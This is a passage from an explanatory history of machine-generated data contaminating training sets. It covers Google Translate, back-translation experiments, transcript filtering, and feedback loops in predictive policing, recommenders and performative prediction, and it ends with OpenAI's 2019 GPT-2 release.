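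Google soon changed its plan, and on 3 June Feldman promised a paid version. On 24 August, Chin (2011) announced a price of $20 per million characters, or about five cents a page, in *Paid version of Google Translate API now open for business*. Customers could now use the API in commercial products. Neither Feldman nor Chin mentioned training data.

A fee would make sense if cost was the problem. It would also deter spammers who earned less than five cents from a page, so it does not rule out Wiggins's theory. But it would hardly discourage a business that wanted a cheap foreign-language website, since Wiggins put human translation between European languages at 8 to 20 cents a word, or $40 to $100 for a 500-word page. The contamination was real and Google's researchers knew about it, but the evidence that it was the motive is circumstantial.

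### Norvig's answer in February 2014

An audience member asked Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, about the problem at a NASA conference at Stanford in February 2014. According to The Register's *Google admits 'garbage in, garbage out' translation problem*, he replied, "It's not a big problem yet – it could get worse." Google mostly dealt with it by judging the quality of each site and discarding examples from sites that looked suspicious.

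Unlike the watermark, this filter can remove bad translations from any source, including other companies and careless people. But it would miss machine translations on a respectable-looking site. It would also tend to miss more of them as machine translation improved, although better translations would presumably do less harm.

Norvig also described the watermark, which he said Google no longer used. The Register reported that the company had retired it because it was not effective. The translator Samuel Murray, who pointed other translators to a video of the talk, wrote in a forum thread that, as he understood it, Google had stopped using the method but might use it again (Murray, 2014). He described a scheme that classified words as "even" or "odd" and favoured translations in which a phrase contained only one kind. This is close to the 2011 design, with one bit for each word.

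Neither account explains what went wrong. The laboratory results were good, so the trouble may have been heavy editing, the many older translations without a watermark, or the output of other systems. The quality filter may also already have removed most of what the watermark would have caught.

### What Google predicted

Google's firmest statements were observations. In 2011 its researchers measured how much of the mined text came from plug-ins, and in 2014 Norvig reported that the problem was not yet big. These findings are compatible, because half of the mined Tagalog text could come from plug-ins while the effect on Google Translate as a whole stayed small, particularly if Google was discarding the worst sites.

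The 2011 paper also predicts that if a program learns from web text without filtering out its own output, it will reinforce its earlier errors. The paper does not specify how many BLEU points the program would lose, after how many rounds of retraining, or at what share of machine text. Venugopal and colleagues wrote that the shares they found were "certainly high enough to affect" systems trained on mined text, but they reported no measurement of that effect.

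Norvig said only that the problem could get worse, and did not predict that Google Translate would deteriorate. The suggestion that its models would "just stagnate" was the reporter's own. Wiggins, who was outside Google, came closer to predicting a decline, but he wrote only that quality could fall and gave no date.

The paper's claim was nevertheless easy to test. A developer could train one system on all the mined Tagalog text and another on the same text without the plug-in pages, then compare their scores on human translations. Venugopal and colleagues had the data for this but didn't report the comparison. No other researcher published an experiment on deliberately contaminated training data until 2014.

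## Experiments with machine-made translations and transcripts in training data, 2014–2022

In *Clean Data for Training Statistical MT* (2014), Michel Simard of the National Research Council Canada mixed machine translations into human ones in known proportions and measured how well the resulting systems translated, an experiment Google's researchers had not reported. Small amounts did little harm, and some systems gained even from text that was entirely machine-made. Other researchers added machine translations to their training data on purpose, often with good results, but by 2021 a team at Google had found signs that such data could hold back larger models.

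### Simard's experiment

Simard trained each system on a clean set of human-translated sentence pairs, then added up to eight times as much material from the same collection. He had both a human and a machine translation of every added sentence, so he could set the machine share at 0, 5, 25, 50 or 100%. He switched between human and machine translations by whole document, or by blocks of 50 sentences where he could not tell documents apart, because a rare term tends to recur within a document and a system may therefore learn it entirely from machine translations.

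| Collection | Languages | Clean pairs at the start | Source of the machine translations | BLEU score of that source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl (European Parliament debates) | English to French | 222,000 | Statistical system trained on Canadian government websites | 26.1 |
| EMEA (European Medicines Agency documents) | French to English | 93,000 | Statistical system trained on Canadian government websites | 31.3 |
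| GALE (texts from a US defence research programme) | Chinese to English | 61,000 | SYSTRAN, a rule-based system | 19.7 |

He avoided Google Translate because Google might have trained it on the same human translations he was using. The machine-made text was always in the language the new system would produce, which he expected to do the most harm.

At 5% the effect was barely visible, and in some cases not statistically significant. On Europarl, added material stopped helping when about half of it was machine-made, which is 44% of the whole training set when the added material is eight times the size of the clean set. On EMEA the limit was somewhat higher. When all the added material was machine-made, both systems did worse than with the clean set alone. On GALE, every mixture helped, including added material that was 100% machine-made.

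### Data better than the learner

The Chinese system had scored 14.0 BLEU on its clean data, below the 19.7 of the machine translations it then learned from. Simard conjectured that adding machine translations to the training data can only help as long as they are better than the system's own.

He tested this by varying the amount of clean Europarl data. A system with 12,500 clean pairs scored 22.4, below the contaminating system's 26.1. Adding wholly machine-made data raised its score at every amount he tried, and it eventually overtook the contaminating system. A system with 200,000 clean pairs scored 29.5, and adding machine-made data could only lower its score. A system with 50,000 clean pairs lost about one point when machine translations doubled its training set, but regained it as he added more of them.

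This is good support for the conjecture, but it does not explain why the Chinese system did so well. Simard also suggested that rule-based and statistical systems may complement each other. He could not separate the two explanations because GALE was too small to train a system that started out better than SYSTRAN.

If the rule holds, old machine translations on the web become more harmful as newer systems improve. A page translated in 2010 might help a weak system for a new language but harm a strong one a few years later. A system should also gain little from its own unselected output, which is no better than what it can already produce.

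### The value of a perfect filter

Simard knew which translations were machine-made, so he could remove all of them and see what a perfect detector would achieve. In most cases with less than 20% contamination, a range he called realistic, removing them made almost no difference. He concluded that it was probably not worth investing heavily in a detector just to clean training data. Filtering helped more as contamination and the amount of added material increased. For the Chinese system, however, removing material that was wholly machine-made threw away useful data.

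Simard acknowledged that nobody knew how contaminated the web was. Google's researchers had traced 42% to 51% of their mined text in Galician, Hindi and Tagalog to pages with translation plug-ins, far above his 20%. At those shares, the added material would have helped his Europarl system little. But translation systems for languages with so little human text were probably weak, and by Simard's rule they might have gained from it. His results do not show whether the contamination Google measured was hurting Google Translate.

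The average scores also did not reflect some changes in terminology. After training on machine-made text, the system for medical documents replaced "package leaflet" with "notice" and "side effects" with "adverse effects", which could be a serious problem for anyone who needs the official terms. On Europarl, by contrast, a system that had left the English word "randomness" untranslated learned a French equivalent from the machine translations.

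### Machine translations that helped

Eight years earlier, Ueffing (2006), in *Using Monolingual Source-Language Data to Improve MT Performance*, had improved a Chinese-to-English system by training it on its own output. The system first translated the documents it would be tested on. A program then estimated how reliable each translation was and discarded the doubtful ones, usually about three-quarters of all the translations. Ueffing trained an extra table of phrases on the rest and added it to the system.

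Scores rose by up to 1.1 BLEU points. The kinds of text that the system translated worst tended to gain most, while political speeches, which it translated best, gained nothing. The extra table helped mainly by giving more weight to reliable phrases that the system already had and that suited the documents. Almost none of the benefit came from new phrases. As Ueffing pointed out, a system cannot learn words it has never seen through this method, or idioms whose meaning differs from that of their parts.

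Simard attributed the apparent conflict between earlier studies and his own results to the choice of texts. In the earlier studies, the machine translations came from the same field as the test, but the original training data did not, so the translations helped the system adapt. In his experiments, all the texts came from the same field. Ueffing's filter also meant the system learned from the better part of its output.

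The most successful use of machine-made data was back-translation, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch applied to neural networks in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015). To improve an English-to-German system, they had a machine translate human-written German sentences into English, then trained the system to turn the machine's English into the original German. Some of the system's training input was therefore machine-made, but the output it learned to produce was written by people. Adding 3.6 million of these machine-translated pairs to 4.2 million human-translated ones raised the system's scores by 2.8 to 3.4 BLEU points.

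Simard had put the machine's text on the target side, where the system would learn to imitate it. If a shopkeeper publishes a Hindi machine translation of an English web page, the pair teaches an English-to-Hindi system to write like a machine. The same pair may be useful as a back-translation for training a Hindi-to-English system, which learns to produce the original English.

The quality of the machine's English mattered less than Simard's rule might suggest. When Sennrich and colleagues replaced a German-to-English translator that scored 22.3 with one that scored 28.3, the final English-to-German system improved only from 26.0 to 26.6. Without back-translation it had scored 23.6. However, in *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (Hoang, Koehn and colleagues, 2018), data from a translator that had barely begun training, with a score of 10.6, gave no benefit.

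### The loss of variety

Researchers at Facebook tried back-translation on a much larger scale in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018). They added 226 million back-translated sentences to about 5 million human-translated pairs and reached 35 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, compared with 33.3 for the commercial service DeepL. They used each human-translated pair 16 times as often as each machine-made one, so human-translated pairs still made up a little over a quarter of the examples used in training.

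Another experiment compared human and machine translations of the same material. Researchers started with 640,000 human-translated sentence pairs, then added either more of these pairs or the same added German sentences with machine-made English. The machine-made version gave 83% of the improvement from the human version on news, and 67% on a more varied test.

How the machine chose its translations made a large difference. Translation systems normally search for the most probable translation. The Facebook team also tried sampling, in which the system picks words at random according to their probabilities. With 24 million added sentences, the average score rose from 31.0 to 31.8 with the usual search and to 33.5 with sampling, although sampling produced more mistakes. One sampled sentence began with "Mr President", which was not in the German. The researchers argued that the most probable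 translations were too regular and did not cover the variety of real text. With only 80,000 human pairs, the usual search did better than sampling, probably because the translator was already so poor that random choices did more harm than good.

In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019) measured how much vocabulary machine translation loses. They trained systems on European Parliament debates, then had them translate the Spanish half of that training data into English. The human English text contained 113,692 distinct words. The translation by a recurrent network, an older neural design, contained 27,349, and the one by a transformer, the newer design, contained 40,629. The networks worked with whole words instead of the word fragments that most systems use, which probably exaggerated the loss.

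Training on the impoverished English barely lowered the BLEU score. A transformer that learned to translate from it into Spanish scored 39.3, compared with 39.5 for one trained on the human English. Nearly all the translation experiments described here rely on BLEU or similar averages, so they could easily have missed the loss of rare words, which is the first stage of model collapse.

### Larger models

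*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues at Google, 2021) studied how much translation models improve as they get larger. For part of the study, the researchers built two English-to-German datasets of about 2.2 billion sentence pairs each, with one side of every pair generated by machine.

Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation models of different sizes on a dataset that paired human-written German with machine-made English. As the models grew, they fitted this data better, but beyond about 400 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) they got worse on every test set. The translator that produced the English had 380 million parameters. The researchers suspected that back-translated data like this helps a large model only if the translator is of similar size or larger. They did not test this with a second translator, so the similarity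 between the two sizes could be a coincidence.

The other dataset paired human English with machine-made German. Even the smallest models soon learned nearly all they could from it, apparently because the machine's German was so simple. By contrast, when models were trained on Google's ordinary web data, larger ones were better at predicting human-written German throughout the range of sizes. The comparison is rough because the ordinary data came from different documents and probably contained machine translations too.

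The researchers also looked beyond translation, warning that the spread of machine-generated text "might hamper the quality of future models trained on web-text" and pointing to the applications that people were building on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They had better evidence than most people who gave such warnings. But they had tested only data in which every pair was half machine-made, and they did not say when, or at what level of contamination, they expected trouble.

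Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, asked whether more data can make up for worse data. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the correct translation. While data is the limiting factor, loss is roughly proportional to

*D*⁻ᵖ,

where *D* is the number of sentence pairs and *p* describes how quickly the model benefits from more of them. Adding random errors to the text, or filtering it less carefully, left *p* almost unchanged. A developer could therefore compensate for such flaws by multiplying the data by a fixed factor.

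Back-translated data, by contrast, lowered *p* significantly, so no fixed multiple of data would be enough. The lower the loss a developer wanted, the larger the multiple would have to be. Presumably, random errors cancel out over many examples, while a translation model repeats the same patterns in all of them.

### Filtering out "transcript-ese"

The study by Ghorbani and colleagues prompted OpenAI's Whisper team to filter its transcripts in 2022. The team loosely described it as evidence about mixtures of human and machine-made data, but the Google researchers had not mixed human pairs with machine-made ones in those experiments. The concern was still reasonable, since the team was training Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and did not want it to pick up "transcript-ese", the stripped-down style of machine transcripts.

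Speech recognisers often leave out features of writing that are hard to hear. The signs of a machine transcript described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* include:

- text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case
- no commas anywhere
- no exclamation marks or question marks
- no paragraph breaks

After training a first version of Whisper, the team calculated its error rate on each source of transcripts. They then inspected the sources by hand, starting with large ones that had high error rates, and found machine captions that their rules had missed.

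These rules work only when a recogniser's transcripts look different from ones written by people. Whisper learned to produce ordinary punctuation and capitals, so the rules would probably miss many of its transcripts if users posted them online.

Developers were still filtering for this reason three years later. In *OLMOASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) collected 3 million hours of English audio with transcripts and looked for signs of machine transcription, including repeated lines. They tested each filter by training a small model and measuring its word error rate (the percentage of words it got wrong) on 14 sets of short recordings.

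| Transcripts removed | Hours left | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, except those not in English | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| Mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
| Repeated lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
| Repeated lines, or mostly capitals | 1.14 million | 21.9% |
| Repeated lines, or mostly capitals or lower case | 0.94 million | 22.6% |
| Poor match with a second, machine-made transcript | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

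The filters clearly helped, but not all of the improvement came from removing machine-made text. Repeated lines can put the words out of step with the audio, which would damage training whether a person or a machine wrote them. When lower-case transcripts were removed too, the result was slightly worse, perhaps because this discarded too much usable data. Ngo and colleagues' most effective single filter compared each uploaded transcript with one from a speech recogniser and rejected the uploaded one if the two differed too much. A machine transcript that is too crude to train on can still show that a caption belongs to a different recording.

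### More than one round

Most of these experiments covered a single round, in which one system produced text and another learned from it. A loss of one BLEU point in that round does not show whether the losses would add up or level off over ten rounds.

Two teams repeated the process. In *Transductive learning for statistical machine translation*, Ueffing, Haffari and Sarkar (2007) ran a version of Ueffing's self-training for 20 rounds on Europarl, and the score rose from 25.3 to 25.7. Hoang and colleagues repeated back-translation in both directions, using each improved system to produce better training data for the other. With 100,000 human-translated sentence pairs, their French-to-English system's score rose from 16.7 to 22.1 after ordinary back-translation, then to 22.5 and 22.6 after two more rounds.

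Both teams kept all their human translations in every round and replaced the old machine translations with new ones. Conditions on the web are less favourable, because old machine translations stay online beside the new ones, and a developer who cannot tell machine translations from human ones cannot keep the human share constant. None of these researchers followed a chain of systems under the conditions found on the web.

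## Feedback loops in recommenders, predictive policing and performative prediction

Recommenders and crime-prediction software go through many more rounds of training than the translation systems did, because their operators keep retraining them on records of behaviour that the software has already influenced. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers worked out why some of these feedback loops stabilise and others escalate. They studied clicks, arrests and loan applications, so applying their results to generated text takes some care.

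### Direct and hidden loops

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and their colleagues at Google warned other engineers that machine learning is quick to put into a product but expensive to maintain. They wrote that feedback loops add to this expense by making it hard to predict how a model will behave once released.

In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it later learns from. A news site that always puts one kind of story at the top of the page learns a lot about how readers respond to those stories and very little about the others. Sculley and colleagues suggested adding some randomness to the model's choices, or keeping part of the data free of its influence. In theory, a bandit algorithm, which deliberately tries uncertain options to learn about them, would be better, but they doubted that such algorithms could handle the number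 of choices in a real product.

In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. If engineers improve the first program, users click differently on the reviews, which changes the second program's training data even though nobody has modified that program. The two systems can belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock-market model could change the firm's trades, and those trades could change the prices a rival's model learns from. Generative models that train on one another's output, which Vu and colleagues studied ten years later, influence each other in much the same way.

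Sculley and colleagues also described "undeclared consumers", which are closer to the problem with web text. If a team leaves its model's predictions in shared files or logs, other engineers may feed them into another model without telling anyone. The proposed remedy was to restrict access, which a company can do with its own logs but nobody can do with the public web. They reported no measurements of these loops and did not mention generated text.

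### Oakland's drug-crime records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes go into the records used for the next prediction.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this loop on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software. The algorithm is based partly on earthquake models. Each recorded crime raises the predicted crime rate in the same area for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

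To check whether the police records were representative, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use independently by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents who match the city's real ones in traits such as age, race and income. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have sent extra police to black residents at about twice the rate for white residents.

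That result shows a model copying a bias in its data, but it doesn't involve a feedback loop because the extra patrols didn't affect the records. Lum and Isaac therefore ran a second simulation in which they increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent extra police, then fed the new records back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted areas and elsewhere kept growing compared with a run without the added crimes.

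The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime, but not how much more they actually find. Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the website of the human-rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because independent data existed for it. She added that the feedback result did not depend on the drug-use estimates, since the algorithm would skew even records that were representative to begin with.

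The Markup (2021), a news site, pointed out that the study used none of the predictions PredPol had given to police. It also reported that PredPol's founders later compared the software with human analysts in Los Angeles and found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour. This is some evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but weak evidence against the feedback loop, because analysts often work from the same records and could produce a similar loop.

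### Why patrols run away to one district

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. In this model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B.

1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the district of that colour.
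2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The researchers wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, so that a district with 60% of the crime would get 60% of the visits. They made the generous assumption that an officer who visits a district finds crime at its true rate.

Even so, the urn fails to divide patrols evenly between identical districts. The share of red balls settles at a random value, and the starting balls determine how likely each value is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The department might permanently send 80% of its patrols to A although B has just as much crime.

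If the districts differ, all the patrols eventually go to the one with more crime. Let *n* be the number of balls for a district and λ the chance that a visit there finds a crime. The next ball added to the urn is for B with probability

*n*ʙλʙ / (*n*ᴀλᴀ + *n*ʙλʙ).

Suppose λ is 10% in A and 11% in B, so that B should get 52.4% of the patrols. When A and B have equal numbers of balls, the formula gives exactly that. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, the officer goes there more often and also finds more crime per visit, so the formula gives 54.8%. The formula always gives a figure higher than B's current share, so that share rises past the correct value and continues to 100%.

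The theorem does not establish how quickly the runaway happens, and for districts this similar it is extremely slow. If both colours grow at their average rates from an equal start, the number of red balls must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B's share reaches 90%. The runaway matters in practice when crime rates differ more, or when the software discards old records.

Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with the Oakland data. The urn started with 609 balls for the district with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the next, and they estimated that the districts had 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, the first district came to receive practically every patrol. They reported similar results when balls did not disappear, although the average growth rates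 imply a slower rise, to about 70% of patrols after 1,000 days instead of about 94%. Keeping old records limits the change in the district's share, much as keeping old human text limits the change in a model when generated data are added to that text instead of replacing it.

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who may report them whether or not an officer is nearby. The researchers added these reports to the urn and assumed that they also reflected true crime rates. The table gives the busiest district's long-run share of patrols when the department splits them between that district and one other. The figures for mixed data come from the researchers' formula, with the two kinds of record weighted equally.

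| Records used | Against the second-busiest district | Against a randomly chosen district |
|---|---|---|
| Share that would match crime | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Crimes found by patrols only | 100% | 100% |
| Crimes found by patrols and reported by residents | about 60% | about 66% |

Data from outside the loop thus replaced runaway feedback with a fairly small error, though Ensign and colleagues emphasised that this error was permanent. In their simulations, PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

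Their correction discards records in proportion to patrols. If police go to A on 90% of days, the department discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. This leaves 10% of the records from 90% of days in A and 90% of the records from 10% of days in B. That works out to 9% for each district, so any remaining difference between them reflects crime. In the urn model, the patrols then approached the correct shares. The researchers also filtered PredPol's inputs this way in 300 simulated one-year runs. Its predictions remained noisy, but they moved around the correct ratio instead of swinging wildly.

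This correction works without changing the algorithm, but it requires knowing how often the model sent police to each district. A police department has that information, but a developer who scrapes the web does not know how much of a topic's text came from models, and so cannot calculate what fraction to discard. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cautioned that it might fail otherwise.

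### Recommenders and sameness

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied what happens when a recommender treats clicks as a record of taste, even though its own recommendations caused some of them. They simulated communities of 100 users. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Users chose based on how much they expected to enjoy an item and how high the recommender had ranked it.

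Four of the recommenders resembled real ones, ranking items by popularity, by their match with a user's known tastes, by what the user's friends had chosen, or by matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from all users' choices. For comparison, a fifth ranked items at random, and a sixth ranked them by how much each user would actually enjoy them.

The researchers ran each recommender in two ways. In one, users chose among new items for 50 rounds, the recommender trained once, and users then followed its recommendations for 50 more. In the other, the recommender began training after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90, using all the choices made so far.

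They measured sameness by pairing similar users and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should like some of the same things, so the researchers subtracted the score that the same users had under ideal recommendations.

After one round of training, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then recovered. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. When the researchers instead paired users at random, the popularity recommender made them most alike, and the recommender based on known tastes made them least alike. Users who got less enjoyment relative to the ideal tended to be those whose choices had become most like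 their neighbours'.

Keeping all the earlier data did not prevent this. The recommender had influenced nearly all the choices it learned from, so more data added little information about what people would have chosen on their own. Chaney and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to correct for this influence by weighting some records more heavily than others, and found that this could increase enjoyment and reduce sameness at the same time.

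They also pointed out that the loop can mislead researchers who test recommenders on old data. Many researchers use ratings released by MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, for these tests. The site's own recommender influenced which films people rated, so a new recommender of the same type will probably score well on those ratings, whether or not it suits people better.

Chaney and colleagues held each user's tastes fixed, but Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let them change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. In their model, a user has a level of interest in each item, and seeing the item can raise or lower that interest. They called a user's interests weakly degenerate if they repeatedly stray arbitrarily far from their starting point, and strongly degenerate if they also stay away.

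The conditions for this are mild. When the recommender keeps showing an item, weak degeneracy follows if interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising and interest below it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy follows if each change in interest is also limited in size and the average push away from the middle doesn't fade as interest becomes extreme.

The DeepMind researchers then simulated a user who saw five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item moved it by the same amount the other way. Every recommender except a random one quickly narrowed its choice to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. In this setting, greater accuracy made the problem worse. Recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly produced it fastest, two bandit algorithms that had to learn those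 interests by trial and error were slower, and random recommendations were slowest.

Random exploration, which Sculley and colleagues had recommended, was an unreliable remedy. It usually slowed the process but could also lead a recommender to the items that were easiest to reinforce. Jiang and colleagues preferred to keep adding new items. If the list of items is fixed, a recommender that runs forever must show at least one of them an unlimited number of times, but if the list grows at least in proportion to time, the recommender can cap how often anyone sees each item.

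The theorems apply to real people only if clicks reinforce interest in this way, and the evidence for that was mixed. Jiang and colleagues cited a study of MovieLens in which the films people saw and were recommended became less diverse over time. They also cited several studies of online news that found no echo chamber, and a Facebook study in which users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

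### Performative prediction and its convergence theorem

Economists had considered a general version of this problem long before. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount the answer that Herbert Simon and others gave in 1954. Suppose a pollster predicts a candidate's share of the vote, and the prediction sways some voters. If the actual share changes smoothly with the predicted one, at least one possible prediction would come true if published. This is because a graph of actual against predicted share is then a continuous line from the left edge to the right edge, which must meet the diagonal where the two shares are equal.

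Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea to machine learning in 2020. They let θ stand for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data once people use that model. They called *D* the distribution map. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the model has no effect on the data, so *D* is constant.

In Hardt's video example, predictions reinforced themselves. They can also work against themselves. Suppose a traffic service predicts the delay on a road, and θ is its prediction in minutes. Drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so the average delay comes out as μ + εθ, where μ is the delay if the service predicts none and ε is the effect of each predicted minute. If the service measures its mistakes by squared error, its best prediction is the average of the latest data:

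θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

If μ is 12 and ε is −0.5, each predicted minute keeps away enough drivers to save half a minute. Starting from zero, the predictions are 12, 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25, and they approach 8. In general, the predictions settle at μ/(1 − ε) if ε is between −1 and 1. If ε is −1, they alternate between 12 and 0 indefinitely, because drivers crowd onto the road after one prediction and avoid it after the next. If ε is below −1, the swings in the formula grow with each round.

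Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two senses in which a model can be good in such a setting.

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data it produces. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

The stable and optimal models coincide in the traffic case if the spread of delays does not depend on the prediction. They differ in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With suitable numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, which raises the true chance to 77%. Its prediction is wrong, but its squared error is lower because a coin that lands heads 77% of the time is easier to predict. Hardt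 and Mendler-Dünner call this steering. A company that cares only about prediction error can therefore gain by making its customers more predictable.

The central theorem states when repeated retraining reaches a stable model. It does so, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols measure the following.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε*d* apart. The distance between distributions is the least average distance that the data points would have to move to turn one into the other.
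- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how steeply it curves upward around its minimum. With a larger γ, a change in the data shifts the best model less.
- β is the smoothness constant, a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. With a larger β, a small change in the data can shift the best model further. (It is unrelated to the β in Hardt's video example.)

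Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. For squared error in the traffic example, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires ε, the size of the effect, to be below 1, which matches the direct calculation.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that every condition is necessary by constructing cases in which only one fails and retraining never converges. They also proved that every stable model is close to every optimal one when ε is small and the loss is well behaved, so a developer who just keeps retraining may end up with a nearly optimal model.

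They tested the theory with real data on 18,357 loan applicants and simulated how the applicants would react to the model. Each applicant adjusted three of ten characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. When these reactions were weak (small ε), retraining settled within a few rounds, and when they were strong (large ε), it never did. A variant that took one small training step per round also settled for small ε, even though none of the tested values met the condition under which its theorem guarantees convergence.

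A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover the models that later generated text and images. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapted the framework by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is reasonable because people see and react to a model's predictions, not its parameters.

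### Generated text in the same framework

Neither Ensign and colleagues nor Perdomo and colleagues discussed generated text or images. Chaney and colleagues came a little closer, noting that Amazon and Netflix were producing content based on data about their customers' behaviour, so recommenders could change which items existed as well as which ones people saw. They presumably meant films and programmes made by people.

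Lum and Isaac mentioned the closest example in passing. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from the number of searches about it, and overestimated cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blamed a change to Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. If they were right, machine-made text had contaminated the search data. The loop was incomplete, because the flu estimates did not influence the suggestions.

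The mathematics extends to generated data more easily than these examples suggest. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the current model and the rest from people, and the model only has to learn an average. If the human average is *m*, the average of the mixture is

(1 − λ)*m* + λθ.

This is the traffic formula with ε = λ and μ = (1 − λ)*m*, so retraining settles at (1 − λ)*m*/(1 − λ), which is *m*. The model's average ends up equal to the human average even if 99% of its training data is generated. Anyone who had applied the theory to web text in 2020 would probably have found it reassuring.

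The calculation is reassuring because it assumes unlimited data in every round, so that each model reproduces its training data exactly. Model collapse begins because finite samples miss rare cases. The error in the policing loop comes instead from where officers look, so ten times as many officers following the same rule would make the same mistake. Perdomo and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for finite samples, but it requires enough data in each round to keep the sampling noise small. Their framework therefore describes a data feedback loop well but leaves out the main cause of collapse.

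In the original version of performative prediction, the distribution map also depends only on the current model, so the same model always produces the same data, whenever people use it. But on the web, text from older models remains after newer ones replace them. Taori and Hashimoto's narrower 2022 model dealt with data that build up over time, and later researchers extended performative prediction in the same direction.

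In 2026 Hardt, who helped create the performative prediction framework, applied it to language models. His analysis assumes that each retrained model matches its training data exactly. The gap between the model's word probabilities and those of high-quality real text is then multiplied each round by λ, the share of generated data. With 90% generated data, the gap halves in about seven rounds. The gap still closes if the share of real data falls over time, provided that the shares from successive rounds sum to infinity. With no real data, the model doesn't change, because his analysis also leaves out sampling error.

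Hardt found that keeping all the old data greatly slows this improvement. If a tenth of the material added in each round is real, the gap shrinks roughly as *t*⁻⁰·¹, where *t* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had shown that accumulating data limits the damage from sampling error. Both results arise because each round changes a large pool of old data only slightly, which protects a good model from gradual damage but also slows a bad model's recovery.

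Other researchers now treat performative prediction and model collapse together. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) both cite research on the two subjects, and both concern generative models that learn from generated data while human preferences help decide which data they learn from. On the web, people choose which generated pictures to post and which posts to share, and recommenders influence what they see, so a picture may pass through a feedback loop of recommendations and clicks before a developer collects it.

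## Warnings about language-model text on the web, 2019–2021

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening line for a page or more in convincing English. Over the next two years, researchers warned mainly about how such text would affect readers, or studied it as a kind of web spam. The clearest statements about the training data of later models came in 2021, in only a few sentences of papers on broader subjects.

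### GPT-2 and its readers

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company explained that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or automate spam and phishing. Each of these misuses harms people who read the text. OpenAI added that the public would have to become more sceptical of text on the internet.

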